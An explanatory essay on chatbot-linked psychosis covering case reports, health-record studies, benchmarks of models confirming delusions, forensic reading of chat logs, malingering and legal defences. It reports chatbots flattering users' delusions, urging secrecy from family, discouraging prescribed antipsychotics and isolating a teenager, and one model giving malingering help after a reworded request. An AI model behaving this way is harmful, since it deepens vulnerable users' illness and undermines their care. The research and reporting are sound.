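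Østergaard asked for case reports, interviews with patients, and experiments that measure how volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity change while they talk to a chatbot. Clinicians have since published several case reports, but most of the experiments have tested the chatbots rather than their users.

### Causing, triggering, reinforcing and colouring

People who say that a chatbot "caused" a psychosis may mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

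| Claim | What it means | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | Without the chatbot, the person would probably have stayed well. | A comparison of similar people who did and did not use chatbots heavily |
| Triggering | The chatbot set off an episode in someone already vulnerable, as lack of sleep might have done. | Heavy use that began before the first symptoms, with no better explanation for the timing |
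| Reinforcing | The replies strengthened or elaborated a delusion the person already held. | The chat log, and signs that the person became more convinced after reading the replies |
| Colouring | AI supplied the subject of the delusion but did not make the illness worse. | The content of the delusion |

Colouring is the easiest to establish. According to the review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, people with psychosis have built the technology of their day into their delusions for over a century.

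Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine Madness*, describe a 41-year-old man who called the police from a hotel because he believed that unseen forces were targeting him over his work with AI. He used cannabis and anabolic steroids, which had made him psychotic before. Caldwell and Ho quote no AI reply that endorsed his fears, but they think AI probably made him worse because he was working ever longer hours with it and hardly sleeping. If they are right, a chat log with no bad replies does not rule out that the chatbot contributed to a psychosis.

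### A student with no psychiatric history

The case of a Danish student in his twenties is the best candidate so far for an illness that a chatbot triggered or caused. Neither he nor his family had a history of mental illness, and he took no drugs and drank little. He was under strain, with a master's thesis to finish, serious illness in his family and a foot injury that kept him from exercising. About three months before he went into hospital, he gave ChatGPT some 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. The answer impressed him, and he began to use the chatbot much more.

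Over about four weeks, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement that could predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT praised these ideas, connected them with world events and urged him to hide them from people who did not understand him. His family first noticed that he was elated and unusually talkative about eight weeks before his admission. His doctors eventually diagnosed a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

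His heavy chatbot use seems to have begun before the mania, which suggests that it triggered the episode. Lack of sleep does not obviously explain the episode, because his smartwatch recorded about eight hours a night, although his family thought he was sleeping less. But giving a chatbot 200 pages of diary could itself have been an early sign of mania. Many people with bipolar disorder have their first manic episode at about his age, and his doctors had followed him for only seven months when they reported that he was well.

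His recovery reveals little about what part ChatGPT played. He kept using it in hospital, where it continued to confirm his beliefs, yet his symptoms eased. He left after five days, still psychotic by his own later account, but his delusions were gone three weeks later even though he never took the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed.

He and his doctors are convinced that ChatGPT contributed to his illness. He had mentioned it when he arrived at hospital, but nobody followed this up for months. Then he read a newspaper article about chatbots and delusions and contacted the journalist, and his psychiatrist read the whole log. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) warn that people may reinterpret their experiences to fit a label they first saw online. The log offers some protection against this, since nobody wrote it with the article in mind.

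### A woman looking for her dead brother

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, report on a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic or manic. She took an antidepressant and a stimulant for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. After a 36-hour "sleep deficit" while on call, she began using ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. Among other things, she asked it to help her find an AI version of her brother, a software engineer, that he might have left behind when he died three years earlier.

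She spent another sleepless night with the chatbot, pressing it to "unlock" information about her brother and to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and as she grew more convinced it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." A psychiatric hospital admitted her several hours later.

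Her delusions cleared on antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and antidepressant, and she resumed using ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep during air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. She also thought ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone.

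Her relapse after she resumed using the chatbot is weaker evidence against it than such a relapse would normally be, because her medication and sleep had also changed, and any of these changes could explain the relapse. By then she was also using GPT-5, a newer model that she found "much harder to manipulate". The log is better evidence that the chatbot reinforced her delusions during the first episode, because it records the reassurance and she became more convinced that same night.

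### Drugs, five hours' sleep and a complete transcript

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who had taken psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine with alcohol at a recreational event. He slept for about five hours in total over the next six nights and talked to ChatGPT at length. Shah and Morrin had a full transcript of one long conversation. The man came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected and that scientists should study it.

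ChatGPT sensibly told him to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but most of its replies encouraged him. "Your brain isn’t fried. It’s finally unboxed," it wrote. When he asked what mania was, it told him that mania usually involves a loss of insight, then treated his question as a sign of strength. It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic he had been prescribed in the emergency department.

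He refused the olanzapine and told staff that the chatbot's advice had influenced him. The chatbot's influence on his refusal is easier to prove than any effect on his beliefs, because the advice, the refusal and his reason are all on record. Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act, and his care plan included the words "no ChatGPT". He improved over two weeks, but by then he was also taking olanzapine, sleeping normally and away from the drugs. He later stopped the olanzapine and still recovered.

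Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause and treat the chatbot as one of several factors that affected his behaviour and treatment. An expert who gave the chatbot a larger role would have to explain why a man who had taken those drugs and barely slept for a week would have stayed well without ChatGPT.

### A patient whose treatment was failing

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was psychotic before his chatbot use became heavy. He had a history of social anxiety and believed that online media contained coded messages guiding him on a mission. After six weeks on an antipsychotic, he had hardly improved and was spending most evenings with a chatbot he called "Noah" and described as "the only person that understands me". The chatbot agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him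 to skip doses. The paper does not mention his sleep or any use of recreational drugs.

His doctors switched him to long-acting injections, so he no longer had to decide each day whether to take a pill. He also agreed with them to delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and use it only briefly and under supervision. Over about three months he became less convinced of his delusions. His improvement closely followed the injections, so the medication may explain most of it. The chatbot may have kept him ill mainly by persuading him not to take his medicine. That would matter to a court too, since treatment refusal was among the Quebec tribunals' concerns.

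### Whether the illness comes first

This patient also illustrates the main rival explanation for all these cases, that emerging illness drives the heavy use, as mania may have in Whittemore's case. People who are becoming psychotic often withdraw from their friends and see special meaning in ordinary events, which they can discuss with a chatbot for as long as they like. Someone looking back would find weeks of intense chatbot use followed by a breakdown, even if the chatbot had not contributed to it.

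Coincidence could also explain some of the reported cases. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Some of them would have been ill anyway. If 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year, a typical estimate, then 200,000 of those 800 million users would do so even if chatbots had no effect. Journalists and doctors could find hundreds of striking cases among those 200,000. As Au Yeung and colleagues point out, nobody has good figures for how many people use chatbots just as intensively and come to no harm.

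Health records go some way towards correcting this, because they include patients whose stories never reached a journalist. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 73 patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way:

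- 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, or 0.013 per cent of all the patients
- 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use
- 17 who used AI for ordinary purposes, such as finding recipes

The last group shows that people with psychosis can use a chatbot without apparent harm. The 0.013 per cent figure is probably too low, because a patient could be counted only if a clinician knew about the chatbot use and recorded it.

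The researchers also judged what part the chatbot had played in the 28 cases of worsening. It had amplified existing symptoms in 18 and become the object of a delusion in six. They classed it as a "catalyst" in only three cases, meaning that it had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person, and left one case uncategorised. These judgements are based on medical notes and use categories that nobody has validated clinically, but they suggest that chatbots reinforce symptoms much more often than they trigger them.

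Seventeen of the 28 (61 per cent) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of the 17 ordinary users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable to chatbots early in the illness. The result would be the same if early illness led people to use chatbots, or if doctors asked new patients more about their recent lives. Records of this kind cannot distinguish between the three explanations, because the notes usually begin when the patient is already ill.

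A similar search in Denmark covered around 54,000 patients, according to The Medical Republic's *Paranoid?*. It found 38 whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences, most often delusions that became worse or more firmly held. The Danish rate, about 0.07 per cent, is five times the Tennessee rate. The gap probably reflects how the two teams searched and what they counted as harm more than any difference between the patients.

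To settle whether chatbots cause psychosis, researchers would need to record people's chatbot use before they became ill and then follow them for years. Until someone does this, an expert can say that a chatbot plausibly triggered a particular episode, but not that research has shown chatbots to cause psychosis. The expert would also be wise to avoid the term "AI psychosis" in court, because jurors may take it to mean that the cause is known.

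Reverse causation is a weaker objection to the claim that chatbots reinforce delusions than to the claim that they cause them, because an illness that leads someone to use a chatbot could still get worse through that use.

### Testing chatbots with scripted delusions

The simplest direct test of whether chatbots reinforce delusions is to send a single message and rate the reply. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) summarises an experiment by Elaine Shen and colleagues, who gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 statements typical of psychosis and 79 similar but neutral ones. Two clinicians rated the replies. The odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times as high for the psychotic statements as for the neutral ones with the free version, and nine times as high with GPT-5. These ratios depend heavily on how rarely replies to the neutral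 statements were rated less appropriate, and do not mean that 43 times as many replies to the psychotic statements received that rating.

Delusions usually develop over much longer conversations, so *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 16 scenarios of 12 messages each. In each scenario, a user moves from loneliness or curiosity to a fixed delusion and then to a harmful plan. The user states the delusion and the plan openly in half of the scenarios and only hints at them in the rest. Another language model scored the replies. For delusions, 0 meant that the reply challenged the belief, 1 that it carried on without confirming or denying it, and 2 that it agreed or elaborated. For harmful requests, 0 meant refusal and 2 full compliance. The last column shows how many times per scenario, out of a possible six, the model urged the user to get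 help.

| Model | Confirming delusions (0–2) | Enabling harm (0–2) | Urging help (0–6) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 4.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 3.75 |
| o4-mini | 0.81 | 0.59 | 2.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.75 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.81 | 1.75 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.26 | 0.76 | 1.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | 1.18 | 0.69 |

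In about 40 per cent of the conversations, the model never suggested help. The models did worse when the user only hinted at what he believed and planned. This fits the allegations about Soelberg and his worries about a printer.

Tests from 2026 use longer or better controlled conversations. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an imaginary user who was isolated, short of sleep and slowly becoming psychotic. Four trained psychology students rated the replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 began to treat the conversation as a possible mental health problem on day 3 and told the user to step away from the chatbot, which the researchers considered premature. Two versions of GPT-5.1 recognised the problem later and offered comfort, but never advised the user to stop talking to them. Four models did not recognise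 the problem within the 30 days.

Those four included Claude Sonnet 4, the best performer in the 2025 test. It may have reacted to the harmful plans in the shorter scenarios but missed a slower decline. Whatever the reason, an expert should not tell a court that a model is "safe" or "unsafe" for deluded users based on one test.

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated pairs of conversations in which the user was equally distressed but deluded in only one, a control that most of this research lacks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5 per cent of their replies. Four open models, which anyone can download and run, did so in 41 to 61 per cent. Some models detected the user's distress about equally well in both conversations but were far less likely to suggest help when the user was deluded. For example, a user who described self-harm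 as a spiritual act might receive approval instead of the crisis line number that a user without delusions would have received.

Long conversations affect models differently, so length alone does little to excuse a chatbot that agreed with a delusion. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) gave five models up to 116 turns of an earlier conversation in which a chatbot had encouraged a user's belief that reality was a simulation. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to become less safe as they received more of the conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more firmly, sometimes by admitting that the earlier replies had been a mistake.

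### From a bad reply to a stronger belief

All these users were imaginary. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead used excerpts from the real logs of 18 people who said that a chatbot had drawn them into delusions. The researchers had a different model reply to each message the person had written. Of the original chatbot replies they scored, 86 per cent contained delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, compared with 16 per cent for GPT-5.4, a newer model. The researchers had picked excerpts that contained such behaviour, so the 86 per cent is not typical of ChatGPT.

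They also ran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, and it scored only 50 per cent. Some of that drop is to be expected, since the test used the worst excerpts. The rest may be due to things the test left out, such as ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that most tests also reach the models through a connection for software developers rather than the app that ordinary people use. A lawyer who reruns a defendant's messages could therefore get much milder replies than the defendant did.

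None of these tests measures whether anyone came to believe something more strongly. *AI Psychosis* (2026) comes closest by tracking delusional language on the user's side of the conversation, but its users are language models imitating people's Reddit posts. Shah and Morrin cite research on real people which found that sycophantic chatbots can make attitudes more extreme and increase overconfidence. That research concerned ordinary opinions rather than delusions, however, and it would be hard to justify an experiment that tried to strengthen a patient's delusions.

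The tests can therefore support an expert's claim that a particular model could produce the replies a defendant remembers. This would be useful in a case like Whittemore's, where the public record contains none of the chatbot's replies. To show that the replies strengthened the defendant's delusion, the expert would still need the defendant's own chat log and evidence of how his beliefs changed.

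### The comparison with folie à deux

Psychiatrists have long known of folie à deux, or shared psychotic disorder, a rare condition in which a person adopts the delusion of someone close to them, often someone they defer to. Several researchers now describe a "technological folie à deux", in which the user's ideas shape the chatbot's replies and the replies strengthen those ideas.

The comparison shows how two parties can build up a belief that neither would have reached alone. It also shows why isolation is dangerous, since a chatbot discouraged the student, and allegedly Soelberg, from confiding in other people. A psychiatrist could use it to explain to a jury how agreement can do unintended harm.

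But a chatbot has no delusion to pass on. Its answers in a new conversation can contradict its earlier ones, and a different model's answers may not agree with them. When Shah and Morrin's patient gave the same prompt to a different chatbot, it suggested he speak to a doctor or other health professional. Au Yeung and colleagues call folie à deux the closest psychiatric analogy but doubt that it fully describes how a chatbot influences belief.

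In the classic form, the dominant person is ill first, and the other may improve once the two are apart. With a chatbot, the user usually brings the delusion, so he more closely resembles the dominant person. Taking the chatbot away may stop the belief from growing, but there is less reason to expect it to cure him. In the published cases, patients who stopped or cut down their chatbot use usually also had medication, sleep or time to help them.

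## How forensic psychiatrists assess a defendant's chatbot use

In 2025 a forensic psychiatrist at the University of California, Davis evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies. She found that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crimes, according to *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), which summarizes a New York Times report. One psychiatrist's cases cannot show how often this happens, but they suggest that evaluators who never ask about chatbots will sometimes miss an important influence on a defendant's delusions.

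Professional advice on assessing chatbot use is still very general. Psychiatric News Alert reported that the researchers who gave ChatGPT statements typical of psychosis want clinicians to ask patients routinely about chatbot use. An editorial in AAPL's journal, *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), urges psychiatrists to learn how the platforms work. No professional body seems to have published instructions for reading a defendant's chat log, so evaluators have to adapt the methods they already use for diaries and letters.

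### Reading the log in order

An evaluator needs the whole log, including any standing instructions the user gave the chatbot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into one conversation after another. An evaluator who hadn't seen the message would think the chatbot's mystical replies in the later conversations were spontaneous.

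The evaluator can then look for the first delusional statement. This is hard because people joke, exaggerate and write fiction. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), three people judged whether users' messages endorsed a delusion. Their agreement scored 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An evaluator would do better to date both the first message that might be delusional and the first that clearly is. Some users drift from one to the other. A participant in the study by Moore and colleagues began writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters.

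Evaluators need to date the first violent intention separately from the delusion, because it may come before the delusion or long after it. Finding it can take a great deal of reading. The 19 people in the same study had sent and received 391,562 messages, or about 20,600 each. Software can help an evaluator find relevant passages, but somebody still has to read them. The researchers used a language model to search for 28 kinds of content, and it marked 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts. Two researchers read all 133 and confirmed only 82. The check covered only marked messages, so it could not reveal any the model had missed.

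For each important idea, the evaluator should also establish who raised it first and what the other side added. A chatbot that agrees that a neighbour is hostile has contributed less than one that suggests a motive, a second enemy or a deadline. Messages after the first mention also matter. Using the same collection of logs, Mehta and colleagues estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of another one, and how quickly that effect faded. A model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbots had no effect on the users.

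Users' delusional messages had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and lasted somewhat longer, although half of it faded within one message. The chatbot's earlier messages had the largest accumulated effect, which was on its later messages. A user may therefore introduce a delusion that the chatbot keeps bringing up for weeks, and an evaluator who looked only for the first mention would miss this.

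Evaluators can also look for reality testing in what the user asked, whether he asked anyone besides the chatbot, and what he wrote over the following days. A single question is weak evidence either way, as the disagreement over Chail's message about Sarai's programming showed.

### The same messages in a different order

An invented example shows how much the dates of messages can matter. A man who has been complaining to a chatbot since February about noise through the wall attacks his neighbour on 20 March. Three messages in the log seem important, and the table gives their dates in three versions of the case.

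| Message | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man writes that he wants to hurt his neighbour | 2 March | 12 March | 12 March |
| The man writes that the neighbour is sending him signals through the wall | 12 March | 2 March | 9 March |
| The chatbot suggests that the noise may be deliberate | 9 March | 9 March | 2 March |

In version A, he wanted to hurt the neighbour ten days before he mentioned any signals. An evaluator would probably conclude that he had an ordinary grudge about noise that later became part of his psychosis, much as Hilliard found with Chail.

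In version B, the wish to hurt the neighbour appeared ten days after the delusion, so the wish could easily have grown out of the illness. The chatbot's suggestion came between the two, so it did not start the delusion, though it may have reinforced it.

The chatbot has its largest role in Version C, where it suggested a hostile neighbour a week before the man wrote about signals. That suggestion was plausible, since neighbours do sometimes make noise on purpose. Even here, the delusional part, the idea of signals, came from the man himself.

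The man might have the same insanity defence in all three versions, since the defence depends on what he understood on 20 March. The order matters more to his sentence and to any claim against the chatbot's maker.

Evidence from outside the log could change these opinions again. If his sister remembers him covering the wall sockets in February to block the signals, version C becomes much more like version B, because he already had the delusion but hadn't typed it. If he had hardly slept since late February, the threat in version A might be an early sign of mania rather than a grudge.

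### Checking the log against other evidence

Forensic psychiatrists routinely compare a defendant's account with police reports, witness statements and relatives' accounts, according to the textbook chapter *Malingering*. Lieslehto and colleagues found that in the Finnish forensic reports, the section on earlier records, which included questionnaires for relatives, predicted the examiners' conclusions much better than the legal documents did. Because a chat log describes the person before the case began, it has more in common with those earlier records than with the police papers it may arrive with.

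The times of the messages can show how little a defendant slept. Someone who writes to a chatbot at every hour for five nights is not sleeping much, even if he later says he was. Long gaps are weaker evidence that he slept, since he may have been awake and doing something else. Drug tests, prescriptions and bank records can help show whether something other than the chatbot explains a sudden change. This matters because in several published case reports the patient had also taken drugs or lost sleep.

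The evaluator should ask the defendant for his account before showing him the log, because he may otherwise fit his memories to it. Once he has seen it, he can explain particular messages, including any he says were jokes or part of a story. The evaluator can also ask whether he thought anyone else would read them. The AAPL journal's editorial cites reporting that some chatbots claimed to be licensed therapists and told users that their conversations were confidential. A defendant who believed his conversations were confidential had less reason to write for an audience, so his messages are better evidence of what he thought at the time.

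### Feigning illness with a chatbot's help

A defendant might also use a chatbot to learn how to fake mental illness. In *A Pilot Analysis Investigating the Use of AI in Malingering*, Gershan, Schoenfeld and Grabb (2025) tested how much ChatGPT 3.5, a free version, could help with this in February 2024. They asked it 15 questions about mental illness, common and uncommon symptoms, malingering and the insanity defence. They asked each question five times, in separate conversations, and three forensic psychiatrists rated each of the 75 answers.

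The psychiatrists rated ChatGPT's answers accurate 80 per cent of the time, partially accurate 14 per cent and inaccurate 6 per cent. No two psychiatrists marked the same answer inaccurate, and one gave 11 of the 13 inaccurate ratings. Some of the apparent mistakes may therefore reflect that psychiatrist's strictness.

The researchers also gave ChatGPT eight harder tasks, such as playing a patient with schizophrenia in an interview. It could imitate individual symptoms but was much worse at combining them into a convincing illness. It refused to help a defendant fake a disorder, then produced a sample interview when the researchers reworded the request.

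Gershan and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT could coach a malingerer, and do so better than an ordinary internet search. Their study only partly supports the first claim, because nobody used ChatGPT's answers to try to deceive an examiner. It doesn't test the second, because they never tried a search engine. They also point out that coaching can backfire, since a defendant rarely knows all the evidence and his invented symptoms may conflict with it, for example with a video of the crime. Feigning schizophrenia for two months on a Finnish hospital ward is also much harder than getting facts about it right.

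The ChatGPT 3.5 results are now mostly of historical interest, because today's models are far more capable and may no longer struggle to portray a whole illness. Developers have also changed how their models respond to requests for help with feigning. *Does generative artificial intelligence pose a risk to performance validity test security?* examined tests that check whether a person is making a genuine effort. Some chatbot answers posed a moderate or high threat to the security of these tests, but the chatbots also objected to helping people feign, more strongly in 2024 than before.

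*The Average Patient* (2026) cites an experiment by Shen and Han in which four models answered standard questionnaires as if they were people with depression or anxiety of varying severity. The models' answers were highly consistent with one another, but most of the depression questions did not work the same way for the models as for real people. Answers copied from a chatbot might therefore stand out. However, the experiment did not involve psychosis or defendants, and a person who had read a chatbot's advice would still give his own answers.

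Tests for feigning mostly look for people who report very rare symptoms or exaggerate common ones. *Development of Cut Scores for Feigning Spectrum Behavior* reports that these tests usually work well, but less well when researchers educate the people who are pretending. A chatbot can provide that education to anyone with a phone. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people who prepare with a current model can pass these tests, and it would be among the most useful studies to do.

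A defendant's chatbot log may contain questions about symptoms or the insanity defence. These are a reason for suspicion but do not prove that he is feigning, because someone who is ill and facing a murder charge might ask the same things. People with real disorders also exaggerate their symptoms. Delusional messages sent well before the offence suggest that the illness is real, unless the defendant was already planning both the crime and the defence.

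### What an expert can tell a court

American federal judges screen expert evidence under Federal Rule of Evidence 702. The side calling the expert must show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on enough facts, and applies reliable methods reliably. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, and whether the field accepts it. Some states still rely mainly on whether the field accepts the method.

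A diagnosis of psychosis will rarely have trouble meeting this standard, but the claim that a chatbot made the psychosis worse might, because no one has a tested method for measuring that effect in an individual. Mehta and colleagues say their model is not suitable for diagnosis. They also warn that a delusional reply followed by a more delusional message does not prove that the reply caused it, since a worsening illness could explain both.

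The search tool that Moore and colleagues built has similar limits, and they recommend it only for broad statistics or for selecting messages for people to read. Their article is also inconsistent about how often chatbots encouraged users who had expressed violent thoughts, giving the rate as a third in some passages and 17 per cent in another. The 17 per cent figure may be an error, because it is also the rate at which the chatbots discouraged violence. An expert who quoted either figure could expect to be cross-examined on it.

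Even better research on groups would not settle whether chatbot use caused a particular defendant's psychosis. Suppose a future study found that heavy chatbot use raised the yearly rate of new psychosis from 25 to 40 per 100,000 people. Chatbots would then account for 15 of the 40 cases, or about 38 per cent. If an expert knew only that a defendant was one of those 40, the defendant would probably have become ill anyway. Chatbot use would have to more than double the risk to be the more likely cause. The defendant's own chat log and history could make the chatbot's influence more or less likely, but the expert would have to use clinical judgement to decide how much.

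Average results may also hide effects on vulnerable people. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, compares chatbots with violent video games, which do not make the average player more violent. It suggests that chatbots could still raise the risk of violence in people with severe mental health problems. If so, a court could learn little about a defendant who was already psychotic from a study that found no effect among ordinary users.

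The expert can usually defend a more limited opinion. The expert might say that the defendant was psychotic on the day of the attack, that he held the belief by a certain date, that the chatbot agreed with it many times, and that his messages then became more certain. The expert could add that the chatbot's replies plausibly contributed to the attack. The evidence will seldom support the much stronger claim that the attack would not have happened without them.

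English courts also restrict psychiatric testimony. In *R v Turner* (1975), which is unrelated to the 2025 appeal of the same name, the Court of Appeal held that jurors do not need a psychiatrist to tell them how ordinary people react to the strains of life. A judge might therefore refuse to let a psychiatrist tell the jury how a flattering chatbot influenced a defendant who has no mental disorder. Sentencing hearings are more flexible, and the US federal rules of evidence mostly do not apply to them, so opinions about a chatbot's influence will probably reach judges more often than juries.

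### Comparing a chatbot with a drug

Even a persuasive expert needs a legal category for the chatbot's influence, and intoxication is one possible category. Becker's Behavioral Health reports that some clinicians told The New York Times they treat patients' chatbot use as an addiction, and one described it as a patient's "meth".

Courts rarely excuse people for what they do after choosing to get drunk or take drugs. They are more sympathetic to someone whose drink was spiked or who reacted unexpectedly to prescribed medicine. A defence lawyer could say that a user who opened a popular app for help with his diary had no more warning than such a patient. The letter *AI Literacy Is a Deflection of Responsibility* supports part of this argument, claiming that developers encourage users to trust chatbots like oracles and that blaming users repeats the way the gambling industry blamed problem gamblers.

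The comparison fails because a drug affects the brain whatever the person taking it thinks, whereas a chatbot's words affect a user only if he reads them and gives them some weight. Even involuntary intoxication is a limited defence in England. In *R v Kingston* (1994), the House of Lords held that a man who had been secretly drugged could still be guilty if he had formed the necessary intent. A company's bad design also does not excuse its customer's crime, just as a casino's design does not excuse a gambler who robs a shop.

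Comparing chatbot use to drug use could weaken a psychotic defendant's insanity defence by helping prosecutors argue that he brought the illness on himself. Some American states recognise "settled insanity", in which a drug-induced psychosis that persists after the drug wears off can still excuse the defendant. A defendant whose delusions continued long after he stopped using a chatbot could make a similar argument, which would be the most promising version of the analogy.

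### Duress and domination

Jay Edelson, who represents several of the families suing OpenAI, told McHugh that what chatbots do is "essentially more like coercion". He argues that they validate and intensify what people say until those people do things they would not otherwise have done.

The criminal defence of duress usually requires that the defendant acted because of a threat of death or serious injury that a reasonably firm person would not have resisted. Praise from a chatbot is not a threat, and a user can close the app. England and most American states also refuse the defence to anyone charged with murder. A psychotic man might sincerely believe that an angel in his phone will punish him unless he kills, but English courts require the fear to be reasonable as well as genuine. His belief is better suited to an insanity defence, and some American courts would excuse a killer who thought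 God had commanded the act.

Domination by another person is a closer comparison. McHugh's article likens the messages ChatGPT sent Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, to the behaviour of an abuser or cult leader. According to the court filing, the chatbot told him that his brother knew only the side he chose to show, while it had "seen it all". Isolating someone in this way is a familiar method of control.

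American juries have heard this sort of argument about the influence of other people. A radical group kidnapped the heiress Patricia Hearst in 1974, and she later helped it rob a bank. Experts testified about coercive persuasion at her trial, but the jury convicted her. Lee Boyd Malvo was 17 when he took part in the Washington sniper killings of 2002 with John Muhammad, a much older man. His lawyers argued that Muhammad had indoctrinated him so completely that he was insane. The jury convicted him of murder but chose life imprisonment over the death penalty. Both results suggest that domination by another person is a poor defence, though Malvo's jurors may have treated it as mitigation.

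A chatbot has far less power over a user than Hearst's kidnappers had over her. It cannot lock him in, and he can give it a new personality or start again if he dislikes an answer. The user who kept restoring his chatbot's character with a pasted message had a good deal of control himself. On this question, the chat log would be better evidence than the testimony of former cult members usually is, because it could show whether a defendant resisted the chatbot's suggestions or kept asking until he got the one he wanted.

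Domination by a chatbot may still count at sentencing. Florida's death penalty law lists acting under "the substantial domination of another person" as a mitigating factor. That wording does not fit a chatbot, which is not a person. But the same law lets jurors consider anything else in a defendant's background that might count in his favour, and a lawyer could present the chat log under that provision.

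## What the cases imply for chatbot design

Developers can change most of the chatbot behaviour that caused concern in these cases, and some already have. The court record offers limited guidance on which changes matter most. Chail's case is the only one in which a judge considered both sides of the conversation and published findings about it. The worst replies attributed to ChatGPT come from undecided lawsuits, and much of the evidence that new safeguards work comes from OpenAI itself.

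### Agreeing with a delusion

The estates of Soelberg and his mother both allege that ChatGPT agreed with his delusions, and several published case reports quote logs in which it agreed with a patient's delusions. But no judge in these cases has found that such agreement contributed to a crime, so the argument for designing chatbots not to agree with delusions is mostly clinical.

The usual remedy is to retrain the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, asked psychiatrists and other clinicians to write ideal answers and rate the model's answers, and trained GPT-5 to follow the guides. OpenAI then measured the results in three ways. In the table, a failure is a reply that did not fully follow the guides.

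| Type of conversation | Failures in real conversations | Failures in an automated test | Unwanted replies, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | down 65% | from 73% to 8% | down 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | down 65% | from 23% to 9% | down 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | down about 80% | from 50% to 3% | down 42% |

The first two measures compare the October 2025 version of GPT-5 with the August version. The clinicians compared the October version with GPT-4o, an older model.

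For psychosis and mania, failures in the automated test fell by almost nine tenths, but the clinicians found an improvement less than half as large. One possible reason is that OpenAI's software graded the model by the same guides the company had used to train it. Training could therefore raise the model's score more than it improved the responses in a psychiatrist's judgment. The clinicians' ratings were also imperfect, since they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

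Independent tests also found an improvement. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, research assistants pasted a simulated user's messages into the ordinary ChatGPT website in 20-turn conversations and graded each reply. GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, counting flattery, escalation, harmful advice and delusion reinforcement. GPT-5 still flattered the user, though, and rarely challenged him. The researchers also tested one model twice through the developer interface, two months apart, and its behaviour reversed. Companies can change a model without announcing it, so a good test result may soon be out of date.

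Newer models are not always safer. When Moore and colleagues replayed real users' messages, GPT-4 Turbo produced delusional behaviour in 32 per cent of replies. The figure rose to about 50 per cent for its successors GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 16 per cent for GPT-5.4.

Developers could also add a warning about a user to a model's input, which doesn't require retraining. *AI Psychosis* tested this by scoring the user's latest message for delusional language and giving the model the score before it replied. The users were simulated, so the experiment could not show whether a patient would benefit.

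### How many users show signs of psychosis or mania

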